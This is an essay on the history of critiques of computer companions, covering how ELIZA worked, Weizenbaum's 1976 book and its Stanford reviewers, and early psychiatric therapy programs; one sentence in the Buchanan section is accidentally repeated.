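# Why early critiques of computer companionship had so little effect on design practice

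## ELIZA and what its critics asked designers to do

A computer companion is a program, toy or robot that people use as a friend, confidant, partner or carer, whether or not its makers designed it for that. Millions of people now talk to one. *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, by the science writer James Gleick, lists Replika, Kindroid, Nomi and Character.AI as leading brands. They charge monthly fees and advertise characters that listen, remember and sometimes flirt.

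Critics have objected to computer companions since the 1960s. They usually argue that people grow attached to machines that only appear to understand them, and that designers should not exploit this. Their objections have had little effect on design practice, meaning what builders do in shipped products and research prototypes, whatever they publish about ethics. There are several competing explanations. The critics may have been wrong, or may have lacked evidence. Research communities may reward people who build things more than people who advise against it. Attachment may be profitable. Builders may have turned the criticism into technique, or no law or institution may have been able to act on it. Some warnings did change products, and those exceptions also need explaining.

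Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the conversation program ELIZA in the mid-1960s. He later became the best-known critic of how people used it, above all in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

### How the program worked

Users of ELIZA (Weizenbaum, 1966) typed sentences on an electric typewriter connected to a shared IBM 7094 mainframe, and the typewriter printed the replies in capitals. ELIZA combined a general program for matching and rearranging text with a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. Writers could swap one script for another, and scripts existed in English, Welsh and German. The script that made ELIZA famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged therapists to reflect patients' words back to them.

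ELIZA read each sentence from left to right and looked up every word in its script's dictionary of keywords, which held at most about fifty in 1966. It also swapped first and second person, such as "my" and "your", so that the reply would be from the program's point of view. Each keyword had a rank, and the highest-ranking one in the sentence decided which rules applied. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I" because Weizenbaum thought that people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind. A suitable reply was "Who in particular are you thinking of".

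Each keyword had decomposition rules, templates for cutting a sentence into numbered parts. Each decomposition rule had reassembly rules, patterns for building a reply from some of those parts and a stock phrase.

Weizenbaum's example sentence "It seems that you hate me" shows how the DOCTOR script, printed as an appendix to *ELIZA*, produces a reply. The only keyword in the sentence is "you". The program swaps the pronouns, giving "It seems that I hate you", and tries the templates listed under "you" in order. One requires "I remind you of" and another requires "I are" (the swap is mechanical, so "you are" becomes "I are"), so both fail. The program then reaches `(0 I 0 YOU)`, in which each 0 stands for any number of words. This template matches and splits the sentence into "It seems that", "I", "hate" and "you". Its reassembly rule is `(WHY DO YOU THINK I 3 YOU)`, where 3 stands for the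 third part, so the typewriter prints WHY DO YOU THINK I HATE YOU.

The program also records that it has used this reply, so it answers the next sentence of the same form with YOU LIKE TO THINK I HATE YOU - DON'T YOU. Five more variants follow before the list starts again. None of this depends on what "hate" means. If the user had typed "It seems that you zebra me", the reply would still have been a question about why the user thought so.

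Many sentences contained no keyword, and ELIZA answered these either with an all-purpose line, such as PLEASE GO ON, or with something it had stored earlier. Whenever "my" was the top keyword in a sentence, the program saved a reworked copy of that sentence for later. In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman types early on that her boyfriend made her come here. At the end she types the single word "Bullies", which matches no keyword, and the program prints a question about whether that has to do with THE FACT THAT YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. The question reads like a therapist's insight, but the program had only retrieved a stored sentence. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) points out that every other reply in the conversation depended only on the sentence just before it, so any further continuity a reader senses is an illusion.

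Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party can know almost nothing about the world without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. ELIZA therefore needed no store of facts, and users credited it with knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves.

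### How people responded

Weizenbaum invited students and colleagues to try the program while he watched. According to IEEE Spectrum, many of them began to confess problems in their lives and relationships, and they still felt a sense of intimacy after he explained how the program worked. He reported in 1966 that some were very hard to convince that no human was typing the replies. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, a visiting computer scientist named Yershov told the Doctor program at Stanford that he was tired from travelling. It printed a request to hear about his family, and he typed out intimate worries about his wife and children while the writer Pamela McCorduck and others looked on.

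ELIZA's most famous user is Weizenbaum's secretary. In his 1967 account, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that she was talking to a machine. She asked to try it, and after a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He presented this as evidence of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. By 1976 he was calling it a case of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His daughter Miriam has since objected that he missed the woman's need for an outlet for her feelings and treated it as stupidity.

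Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because its output resembles human talk. Berry and Ciston (2024) quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1995 definition, which concerns people who read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols. The effect does not require a false belief about what one is talking to, since the secretary had no such belief and still wanted privacy.

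The evidence from these early users is not very strong. Weizenbaum published anecdotes and did not report how many people reacted this way. Berry and Ciston compared drafts of the sample conversation, from March 1965 onward, and found that he had tidied it before publication. They also point out that later writers often merge the secretary with the "young lady" of that conversation. For a time they wondered whether both women were composites, but in August 2024 they added that they were now nearly certain of the secretary's name. New users were also told to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. By Weizenbaum's own account, the replies got worse very quickly when someone did.

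Some of what Weizenbaum came to call delusion was users cooperating with the program. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied people using ELIZA and a related program between 1967 and 1969, took a similar view. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs his argument that the programs felt human to many users because they exploited the ordinary work people do to make sense of any conversation. On that reading, the users were not foolish and education would not stop them from responding this way, which makes Weizenbaum's warning harder to dismiss.

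### The experiment that Weizenbaum did not run

Weizenbaum may not have meant to build a chatbot. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that ELIZA was a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine prints, and that DOCTOR was just the demonstration. The full title of the 1966 paper calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines, and the paper also proposes experiments. One would degrade the program's performance step by step to find the point at which people stop finding it credible. Another would tell people that they were dealing with a machine and see what they came to believe about it. Weizenbaum's archive at MIT holds a signed outline of a companion paper about people who feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment. In 1962 he had already published a short article about a board-game program,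 *How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent*, in which he accused people who wrote such programs of setting out to fool their observers.

Shrager presents this as a hypothesis, and some evidence counts against it. McCorduck's history of AI, drawing on interviews with Weizenbaum, describes ELIZA as a simulation or caricature of a therapist. Weizenbaum also never ran the experiments, though psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used the program for their own studies. The 1966 text still makes the hypothesis plausible. If it is right, Weizenbaum was the person best placed to measure the ELIZA effect and had planned to do so, but critics spent the following decades without the data.

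ELIZA's therapist spread through copies. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the company that built the core of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, read the 1966 paper and wrote a version in the programming language Lisp, which travelled over that network to university AI laboratories. In 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed a BASIC version by Shrager that was short enough to type in at home, and owners of the first mass-market personal computers did so. Nobody saw the original code for at least fifty years, until Shrager and the archivist Myles Crowley opened a box of Weizenbaum's papers in 2021.

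In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they got that code running again on an emulated IBM 7094 on 21 December 2024. It reproduced the published conversation except in two places, where the recovered version lacked a type of rule described in Weizenbaum's paper, and it crashed when a user typed a number. It also had a teaching mode that Weizenbaum had mentioned in a single sentence. A user could enter this mode by typing a plus sign, then display the rules behind any keyword, rewrite them, and return to the conversation. Ciston, Berry and colleagues (2026), in *Inventing ELIZA*, accordingly describe the system as a chatbot inside a conversational programming environment, much more sophisticated than earlier accounts had suggested.

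### Six requests

Over sixty years critics have asked designers for many things, but most of their demands come down to six.

1. Do not build machines for certain human roles, such as the psychotherapist's, as Weizenbaum demanded in his 1976 book.
2. Do not give a program a human persona or let it say "I", as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has urged interface designers since the 1980s.
3. Tell users that they are dealing with a machine, which the AI researcher Toby Walsh proposed in 2016 to make a legal duty.
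4. Let users see how the system works and where its understanding gives out, as Weizenbaum asked in 1967.
5. Do not optimise a product for attachment, a demand that the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris has pressed on technology companies.
6. Do not let machines replace human care, as the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the sociologist Sherry Turkle have asked on behalf of old people in particular.

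In the rest of this report, a critique counts as having had an effect to the extent that shipped products and research prototypes came to meet these six requests. Citations, ethics codes and conference panels do not count.

The requests differ in how much they restrict a builder. Keeping machines out of therapy or care can rule out a whole product, while a notice that says "this is a machine" requires almost no change. That may be one reason to expect more success with such notices, and also one reason to doubt how much that success is worth. Weizenbaum never hid from the secretary that ELIZA was a program, so the request for disclosure was met in her case, but she still sent him out of the room. The program did speak in the first person, printing I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED in the sample conversation. Weizenbaum also wrote in 1967 that a principal aim of DOCTOR was "to keep the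 conversation going", even if the program had to conceal its misunderstandings to do it. Companies that now count minutes or messages have the same aim.

It bothered Weizenbaum enough that ELIZA concealed its misunderstandings that he changed the design. In the same 1967 paper, he wrote that the aim should shift from concealing misunderstanding to explaining it, and he showed a new script that did so. When a user gave the radius of a ball and then asked for its area, the program printed its assumption that a ball is a circle and waited for a yes or no. The user typed no, and it tried "sphere" instead. At least one of the six requests therefore came with a working example from ELIZA's own creator, a year after he published the program.

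### Four fates of a warning

When a critic makes one of these requests, builders can respond in four ways. They can dismiss it as mistaken or irrelevant. They can defer it, on the grounds that the technology in question does not exist yet. Weizenbaum did this himself in 1967, when he considered what place such programs might have in serious psychotherapy. He said that it was not his field and that the technical problems would postpone any such use for a very long time.

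Builders can also absorb a warning by turning it into a design technique or a formality. For example, a designer might read Weizenbaum's observation that people confide in a program that reflects their words back, and conclude that the next product should reflect more words back. A company might print a disclaimer under a character without changing the character. Finally, builders can adopt a warning by acting on it as the critic asked.

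In practice, the hardest distinction to draw is between absorbing a warning and adopting it, because either can put the critic's name in the bibliography and the critic's vocabulary in the product announcement. A warning has been adopted only if the product changed in the way the critic wanted. The same warning can also be adopted by a hospital and dismissed by a start-up in the same year, or deferred for thirty years and then absorbed within months of the technology becoming available. Builders who dismissed a warning were right to do so if the critic was wrong about the harm.

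## Weizenbaum's warning and the replies of AI researchers, 1965 to 1977

Before many people had seen ELIZA, Weizenbaum was worried about what programmers would agree to build. In 1965 he took part in an annual symposium of computer specialists at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. A trade magazine printed part of the discussion that August. Weizenbaum recalled that atomic scientists had felt after 1945 that "they had known sin" and had started a bulletin. Its cover carries a clock showing how near the world is to catastrophe. He said that computer people might be publishing one too by about 1984, with the hands at five minutes to twelve. He hoped that they could behave well enough in the meantime not to need it.

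The discussion had begun with a comparison to doctors. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, said that a doctor asked to cut off a patient's big toe will do it only if he agrees that it should come off, and that hardly anyone in computing thought that way about the jobs customers brought them. Barry Gordon of the Service Bureau Corporation replied that if a company wants to inject all its staff with penicillin every week to reduce absences, the company doctor can cite medical ethics and the Hippocratic oath. A programmer given a foolish order can at best act as a conscientious individual, and Gordon did not expect that to change until a professional body wrote rules. Weizenbaum agreed that computing needed a standard of right and wrong that could bring a programmer to say "I will not do this", but added that no such standard was even in sight.

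Weizenbaum did not say who should enforce limits on the use of computers. Remote terminals would soon let almost anyone use a large computer, but he opposed controls on what people did with them. He pointed out that gangsters misuse the telephone, but that preventing this would mean listening in on everybody. He was also sceptical of committees. He wanted MIT to teach computing differently, but he expected that two or three years of persuading heads of department would achieve nothing. So he taught his course in his own way and trusted others to follow his example.

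The historian Zachary Loeb, in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, a study of Weizenbaum's letters to the social critic Lewis Mumford, points out that these worries predate the public reaction to ELIZA. Weizenbaum later said that this reaction moved him to write his book, but it probably gave him his best example of something he already believed.

### The argument of *Computer Power and Human Reason*

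In 1972 MIT gave Weizenbaum two years' leave to write a critique of AI. Mumford and the linguist Noam Chomsky encouraged him, according to an obituary by the computing historian Martin Campbell-Kelly, and the book became a bestseller when it came out in 1976. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Weizenbaum asked what computers ought not to do even if they could. He saw no limit, in principle, to the intelligence a computer might attain. But he thought a computer would learn about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human affairs. Nobody knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, and therefore "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

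The book is long and wanders. The most useful summary is by a critic, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced it to three steps:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot capture every part of human experience.
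3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Psychotherapy was the clearest example of such a task, and the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby had already been writing therapy programs since the 1960s. Weizenbaum ruled out projects that put a machine where a person should offer "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". He asked what a therapist who saw himself as an information processor following rules could think of his patient.

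Weizenbaum (1976) explained the objection most clearly when he defended the book in *A Response to John McCarthy*, where he compared therapists with surgeons. A surgeon has to keep some psychological distance from the patient in order to cut, and Weizenbaum thought that many surgeons ended up seeing everyone, including themselves, as objects. He believed that nobody should ever lead a patient to see himself that way, and he feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image". He also believed that the practice would spread an idea of what a human being is that would do far too much harm to human culture. In a 1977 article that Loeb quotes, he added a third reason, that ELIZA's only power was to deceive and no humane therapy should rest on deception.

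The first two grounds are predictions. Researchers could in principle check whether patients who confide in a program come to think of themselves as mechanisms, though a change in a whole culture's idea of humanity would be much harder to detect. Weizenbaum offered no data for either, and wrote "I believe" and "my fear is". The deception argument does not depend on results, but it is weaker when users know they are talking to a program, as his secretary did.

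### McCarthy's two reviews

John McCarthy had named artificial intelligence in the 1950s and ran Stanford's AI laboratory. In March 1976 Weizenbaum told Mumford that McCarthy disliked the book but could find no fault in it except the style, which McCarthy accused him of learning from Mumford. Weizenbaum was delighted. McCarthy's review that year for the newsletter of SIGART, an association of AI researchers, listed many more faults, and Weizenbaum answered it point by point in an ARPANET message on 16 April.

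Some of McCarthy's charges were wrong. He took the book's first main point to be that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans, although Weizenbaum had written that he could see no such limit. He also charged Weizenbaum with wanting to give up on any problem that AI had not solved in twenty years, but Weizenbaum had called it wrong to argue from present ignorance that something is impossible.

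Other charges had no bearing on whether the book was right. McCarthy said repeatedly that its positions came from the "new left", and he warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum likened the first charge to the older insults "pinko" and "commie" and called the second indecent. McCarthy was partly right about where the ideas came from. The historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), in *Schlecht gealtert* ("Badly Aged"), finds the theme of alienation, which the New Left had made popular, throughout the book.

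McCarthy and Weizenbaum came closest to a real argument when they discussed therapy. They agreed that people should sometimes practise psychotherapy, and that computers should not do what nobody should do. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm came with the cure. He could not see how a computer could cure anyone in a sufficiently broad sense of the word.

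If, as Weizenbaum replied, a real cure requires that patients not come to see themselves as objects, and machine therapy necessarily makes them see themselves that way, then no clinical result could count against him. McCarthy's test was also flawed, because it left out the harm Weizenbaum was describing. A trial could have addressed both problems by recording patients' symptoms and asking how they had come to think of themselves, but Weizenbaum did not suggest one.

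McCarthy reviewed the book again for the magazine *Physics Today* in January 1977, and this time he made a better case. He quoted passages in which Weizenbaum seemed to refuse to argue, such as his claim that the thought of connecting animal brains to computers should disgust every civilised person. McCarthy accepted that success in modelling the mind would raise moral and factual questions of policy, and that the public was entitled to decide them. But he thought it would be absurd for the presidential candidates of 1976 to debate whether computer programs should do psychiatry "while there are none that can". He wanted people to discuss the benefits and drawbacks of such programs once they became concrete, and to stop talking about obscenity.

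McCarthy also defended the freedom to adopt a hypothesis tentatively, such as the idea that a person is a simple organism in a complex environment. Weizenbaum thought that adopting some hypotheses could be immoral, and McCarthy replied that scientists who pick facts to support comforting views lose much of their value to society. That is a sound rule for research, but a hospital therapy program is a service to patients, and a hospital can decline to offer it without closing any line of inquiry. Weizenbaum condemned both the hypothesis and the service in the same book, which made him easy to answer.

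### Lederberg and Buchanan

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford, wrote a review for the *New York Times Book Review*, which accepted it but apparently never printed it. Lederberg and Buchanan had worked together on DENDRAL, a program that helped chemists determine molecular structures, so both had a stake in the field.

In a first version dated 19 March 1976, Lederberg (1976) complained that it was hard to engage Weizenbaum on particular policies. Weizenbaum rejected "instrumental reason" in human affairs, roughly meaning reasoning only about the best means to a given end. Lederberg also feared that sweeping attacks might discredit researchers with modest and achievable goals. He compared Weizenbaum with people who had insisted that chemistry could never explain how cells reproduce, and blamed that belief for long delays in discovering the structure of DNA. He named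 no AI project that Weizenbaum's book had harmed.

Lederberg conceded more than McCarthy did. He thought Weizenbaum had one persuasive point, that compassion and judgement need a lifetime's experience of being human, including shared love. He considered it unlikely and undesirable that machines would ever have such experience, so he expected many realms to remain uniquely human. He also agreed that nobody should trust a complex program just because its designers were clever, since such a program was an experiment that only experience could validate.

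Lederberg added a paragraph on psychotherapy to the later text of his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, and it contains the two best questions in the dispute. He asked whether ELIZA's users were really confused, or whether many of them got something out of the dialogue while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. He also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that such a program helped people, and at a reasonable cost. He called the existing answers speculative and anecdotal. He was sceptical of machine therapy himself but did not consider that a reason to dismiss it. He argued that patients do most of the work in therapy anyway, and that a machine might help them do it in the way a book can.

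Lederberg's first question addressed the weakest part of Weizenbaum's evidence, but he did not go on to propose a study. Sarasin has since made a similar criticism, that Weizenbaum never supported his claim that brief contact with ELIZA caused delusions in normal people. Sarasin also finds Weizenbaum's surprise slightly feigned, since he had built the program to imitate a therapist.

Buchanan agreed that the book deserved discussion and went through its premises one at a time. He wrote that the rule against treating people as less than whole persons is harder to apply than it looks, because we sometimes want to be treated anonymously, as when we vote. He objected that the rule against projects with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects would cover nearly all interesting research on energy, communication or transport. He also argued that anyone who took the argument to its extreme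 would have to rate the worst human decision-makers above the best possible program.

Buchanan objected most strongly to Weizenbaum's refusal to give reasons. Biologists had recently proposed a moratorium on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Weizenbaum asked why they felt they had to give reasons, since he thought the duty to protect life from being treated as an object was reason enough. Buchanan answered that the public and its legislators cannot make informed decisions if scientists do not explain their reasons. Weizenbaum's book ended by urging readers to say no when an inner voice tells them that an act is wrong. Buchanan replied that we do not know what another person's conscience tells him, so knowing that he has consulted it does not necessarily make us feel safer. This is the hardest objection for Weizenbaum to answer, because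 a programmer who sincerely hears no such voice has done everything the book asks.

because a programmer who sincerely hears no such voice has done everything the book asks of him.

Buchanan preferred the approach of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had wanted to give humans the properly human tasks and computers the rest. But Wiener's rule does not settle which tasks are properly human, and Weizenbaum had at least named some. Buchanan's practical advice was better. He thought a program became less dangerous, whoever used it, if it could show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. Weizenbaum had built something similar into ELIZA in 1967. On this point, the two men largely agreed that users should be able to see the limits of a program's understanding.

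Stanford was preparing a memo of McCarthy's, Lederberg's and Buchanan's reviews of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, and Buchanan invited Weizenbaum to comment on all three. In his reply of 22 September, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he did not find Buchanan's review offensive and so did not feel "compelled by anger" to respond. He thought a response would need considerable thought and careful writing because the review was deep, and he did not expect to find the time. He let stand his rebuttal of several pages to McCarthy's review, the crudest of the three, but wrote none to Buchanan's, which was the most careful.

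Lederberg revised his review after Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, objected to a sentence in it, but McCarthy would not revise his. Lederberg's first version said that people who deify machines deserve the human sacrifices that may result. The later version replaces that sentence with a warning about giving up moral responsibility. Lederberg (1976) described this as a single change, made because Weizenbaum had pointed out a meaning Lederberg did not intend.

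### Who was fit to review the book

Daniel Greenberger, a physicist at the City College of New York, objected to McCarthy's second review on procedural grounds. In *Book-review complaint*, a letter that *Physics Today* printed in May, Greenberger (1977) wrote that the magazine had let "the wolf tend the sheep", since the book severely criticised McCarthy's own work. He thought McCarthy had every right to be angry and to defend himself, but that readers had a right to an impartial review by someone knowledgeable and uninvolved, after which both sides could reply.

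The complaint about the magazine is fair, but it is less clear who could have met the standard, because in 1976 most people who knew AI well enough to judge the book either worked in the field or had a public quarrel with it. Some of the book's admirers were not disinterested either. Greenberger listed Mumford and Chomsky among the people who recommended it, but both had encouraged Weizenbaum while he was writing, and Mumford had read the whole manuscript.

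Reviewers further from the dispute, several of whom Sarasin surveyed, disagreed with one another. The sociologist Robert Bierstedt sided with Weizenbaum's humanism, while the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson found his criticism of technology private and idiosyncratic. Another sociologist, John Crowther, thought the book had little to offer colleagues who wanted to use computers to understand society. The harshest was the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who did not depend on Pentagon funding. He wrote in 1980 that the dangers lay in global power structures and that appeals to scientists' consciences distracted from them. His objection resembles the one Gordon made at the RAND symposium fifteen years earlier, that a programmer with a conscience can do little without an institution behind him.

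### Agreement in private

Weizenbaum had been nervous about his colleagues for years. While writing the book, he told Mumford that he was as frightened as a layman who has to perform surgery. In November 1974 he reported with relief that graduate students in AI had read the manuscript and agreed that its subjects belonged on the agenda. On 12 March 1976, shortly after publication, he wrote that the many colleagues who had thanked him and said they shared his concerns "have not uttered them publicly". He was pleased that the book made it easier for them to hold unconventional opinions but saddened that they would not voice them.

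Weizenbaum is the only source for this silent support. He did not name the colleagues, people are often polite to an author, and Loeb notes that Mumford's side of the correspondence has not survived. Still, his account is consistent with Hamming's remark in 1965 that very few of his own colleagues had the courage to refuse problems they thought were not worth doing. The letters and reviews do not show how many of the silent sympathisers would have accepted a rule against machine therapists, which is much more specific than sharing a concern.

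Those who did speak in public were often hostile. In April 1976 Weizenbaum went to a conference where the historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg attacked "the enemies of technology", Mumford above all. In 1979 an essay by Weizenbaum appeared in *The Computer Age*, a collection edited by two of his MIT colleagues, and it was the only chapter that the editors followed with rebuttals, of which there were two. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck, replying in *The New York Review of Books* to his review of their book, called him "the Torquemada of computing", after the Spanish inquisitor.

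Loeb argues that Weizenbaum was not the lone prophet he is often taken for, since he belonged to a community of critics that included Mumford. That is right as intellectual history, but Mumford and most of the others were humanists who did not write programs. Mumford had told Weizenbaum that it sometimes matters when a member of the scientific establishment says what humanists have been shouting for ages. Weizenbaum did say it, but very few people in the laboratories joined him in public.

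### Tone, breadth and interest

The book's tone hurt Weizenbaum's case. He devoted a chapter to "compulsive programmers", whom he described as unkempt men with sunken, burning eyes and compared to gamblers, though they were among the people he needed to persuade. Lederberg complained that he bludgeoned colleagues with twenty-year-old quotations, and Buchanan mentioned backbiting. Benjamin Kuipers, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote in the SIGART newsletter that the book raised important concerns but obscured them with harsh accusations against AI researchers.

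The book's breadth also weakened its influence. Weizenbaum attacked machine psychiatry, speech recognition, recombinant DNA research, psychological testing and pure science in one volume, so a reader who thought him wrong about one had an excuse to ignore him on the rest. Someone who wanted to act on his warning about machines that seem to understand would have found little in the book to apply when writing a program. The 1967 paper, which included a working script, had been more helpful.

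AI researchers also had interests to defend, since the Pentagon's research agency paid for much of their work at MIT and Stanford. Weizenbaum wrote that the chief sponsor of speech recognition research saw it as a step towards an automated battlefield, and he expected governments to use it for snooping. McCarthy protested, but Weizenbaum could cite a *New York Times* report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency was already sorting intercepted cables and telexes by computer. He thought telephone calls were left out because of technical limits that speech recognition would remove. Lederberg agreed that the technology might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but weighed this against the benefit of freeing office workers from typing out other people's words.

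The three Stanford reviewers can be roughly compared because they worked at the same university, had similar stakes in AI and reviewed the same book in the same year. McCarthy was scornful, Lederberg mixed and Buchanan courteous. Shared interests therefore do not explain the differences in tone, which probably owe more to temperament and the book's insults. But all three concluded that the research should go on, and none accepted that a whole class of programs was off limits. The reviews do not show whether they held this view out of self-interest or conviction. A politer and narrower book might have led to a longer discussion of machine therapy and perhaps some joint work on programs that explain their reasoning, but it seems unlikely to have persuaded researchers to give up entirely on programs that act as therapists.

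### Waiting until the technology exists

McCarthy's argument for waiting has lasted longer than the rest of the dispute, and it has considerable merit. People are bad at predicting technology. Lederberg pointed out that in the 1950s AI researchers had wrongly promised high-quality machine translation and master-level chess "within the visible future". Critics who forecast the harms of unbuilt machines may be just as wrong. An early ban can also prevent benefits that nobody has thought of yet. Recombinant DNA is the strongest example against Weizenbaum, because by 1978 scientists were using it to make human insulin in bacteria.

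The same example shows a third option besides waiting and a ban. The biologists voluntarily paused some experiments in 1974, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and then resumed work under rules that matched the containment to the estimated risk. They did this before anyone had come to harm. AI researchers knew about the moratorium, since McCarthy and Buchanan both discussed it in their reviews, but neither suggested an equivalent for programs that talk to patients. Weizenbaum could have held up the moratorium as a model, but he complained that the biologists had given reasons for it at all.

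McCarthy was right that no program in 1976 could do psychiatry well. But Weizenbaum's warning also concerned how people respond to a program that seems to understand them, and people had already been confiding in DOCTOR for ten years. Copies of it ran at universities across the ARPANET, so researchers could have studied its users without waiting for a better program. Lederberg's two questions would have been a good place to start.

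The other problem with McCarthy's argument is that he did not say who would reopen the question or what would count as the technology having arrived. Without that, people can dismiss a debate as premature and later as out of date without ever having held it. Christian Sandvig (2015), a communication scholar rereading Weizenbaum, described the book in *What I'm Reading This Week* as a contribution to a debate that "has now passed by", with its serious discussion of whether computers would serve as psychotherapists. Eight years later OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice. Within days the company's head of safety wrote publicly that she had just had a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with it (The New Republic, *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*). The costs and benefits that McCarthy wanted to weigh were now concrete, and the product already had paying users.

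## Psychiatrists and computer therapy, 1966 to the present

Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist whose therapy programs Weizenbaum objected to, had worked in a large state mental hospital. Patients there were lucky to see a therapist once a month, according to *The ELIZA Effect*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible. That experience gave him an argument for computer therapy that AI researchers lacked. Psychiatrists could also settle some disputes by treating one group of patients and comparing it with another.

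In February 1966, Colby, Watt and Gilbert argued in *A computer method of psychotherapy* that computers could help relieve the shortage of therapists in mental hospitals and psychiatric centres. They said a time-shared computer, which serves many terminals at once, could handle several hundred patients an hour. The therapist would help design and run the system, and would become much more efficient because he no longer had to see patients one at a time. They added that the program was not yet ready for clinical use.

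By this argument, even a mediocre program might leave a patient better off if he can use it at any time and otherwise gets one conversation a month. According to the Computer History Museum, Colby thought that an artificial therapist, whatever its drawbacks, was better than the situation at the time.

Colby's program worked much as ELIZA did, but its purpose was to help patients. Spitzer and Endicott (1975), in *Computer Applications in Psychiatry*, describe a patient typing whatever he liked at a teletype and getting back questions, rephrasings, offers of help and an occasional interpretation. In one conversation, a person typed that he hated the program and that it was a stupid machine. It asked what he did not like about it, and he answered that it could not experience what he experienced. The program printed TELL ME MORE ABOUT SUCH FEELINGS. Spitzer and Endicott concluded that such programs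 were a long way from practical use.

Colby and his colleagues reported in 1966 that almost everyone who used their programs felt annoyed or frustrated, because the computer often failed to answer pertinent questions. Weizenbaum, by contrast, told stories of people who could not be torn away from ELIZA. Some of the difference may be because his users were pretending to be patients, while Colby's had been promised help. Either way, the ELIZA effect was less dependable than Weizenbaum's anecdotes suggest.

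### The reply from the understaffed hospital

Many psychiatrists shared Weizenbaum's unease. Around 1970 an American Psychiatric Association task force acknowledged the profession's anxiety about the "possible dehumanizing effects" of computers and the threat to privacy.

The clinicians who built programs replied that neglect was more dehumanising than computers. Colby wrote in 1967 that it was dehumanising to "herd" thousands of patients into hospitals, and that computers might help to rehumanise them. In 1981 John Greist and Marjorie Klein, of the University of Wisconsin, wrote that people who resisted computer treatment were "often blind to large, understaffed state hospitals". They said that these hospitals and community clinics did little but sort patients, often for treatments that were unavailable or inefficient. *An investigation of computer-assisted cognitive-behavior therapy in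 the treatment of depression* (Selmi, Klein and colleagues, 1982) repeated both arguments and cited Weizenbaum as an example of resistance to computer treatment.

This answers part of Weizenbaum's case, since a crowded ward can make patients see themselves as objects without any computer. But the reply justifies a program only where the alternative is neglect. Governments, hospitals and insurers decide how many therapists to pay for, and a cheap program may make them less willing to pay for more. 99% Invisible raises this worry about present-day chatbots.

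Selmi and colleagues themselves gave some reason for the worry. They borrowed an economic argument from two psychologists, who had called mental health care "pretechnological" because a highly skilled craftsman did the whole job. In other industries, less skilled workers with better tools had replaced craftsmen, which had cut costs. If the reason for using a computer is to cut costs, the computer will stay even after the shortage of therapists ends.

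Most psychotherapists were not convinced. Selmi and colleagues admitted that there was no widespread interest in conversational programs, and in 1987 *The Inhuman Computer / the Too-Human Psychotherapist* called therapists' rejection of them understandable. For about two decades, clinics mostly did what Weizenbaum had asked, though probably less because of his book than because the programs took years to write and did not work very well.

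### Programs that did not pretend to understand

The clinicians made progress when they stopped trying to imitate open conversation. In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Lang built a device that treated phobias by playing taped relaxation instructions and asking patients to imagine feared things in order of difficulty. A patient who became anxious pressed a switch, and the device went back to an easier step. According to Spitzer and Endicott, comparisons suggested that the device worked as well as a live therapist.

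Warner Slack, a physician who had pioneered computer interviews with patients, went further with an experiment in which the computer asked people to talk into a microphone about things that mattered to them. It did not process their words, and used only the presence of sound to choose when to print encouragement. People talked easily and personally, though they said more to doctors. In *Computer-assisted soliloquy as an approach to psychotherapy*, Slack, Porter and colleagues (1990) later presented talking alone as a form of treatment, arguing that a therapist's presence can make patients less frank. Joshua Lederberg had asked in 1976 whether ELIZA's users knew that they were at best talking to themselves. Slack's patients could hardly have thought otherwise, so Weizenbaum's complaint about deception does not apply to them.

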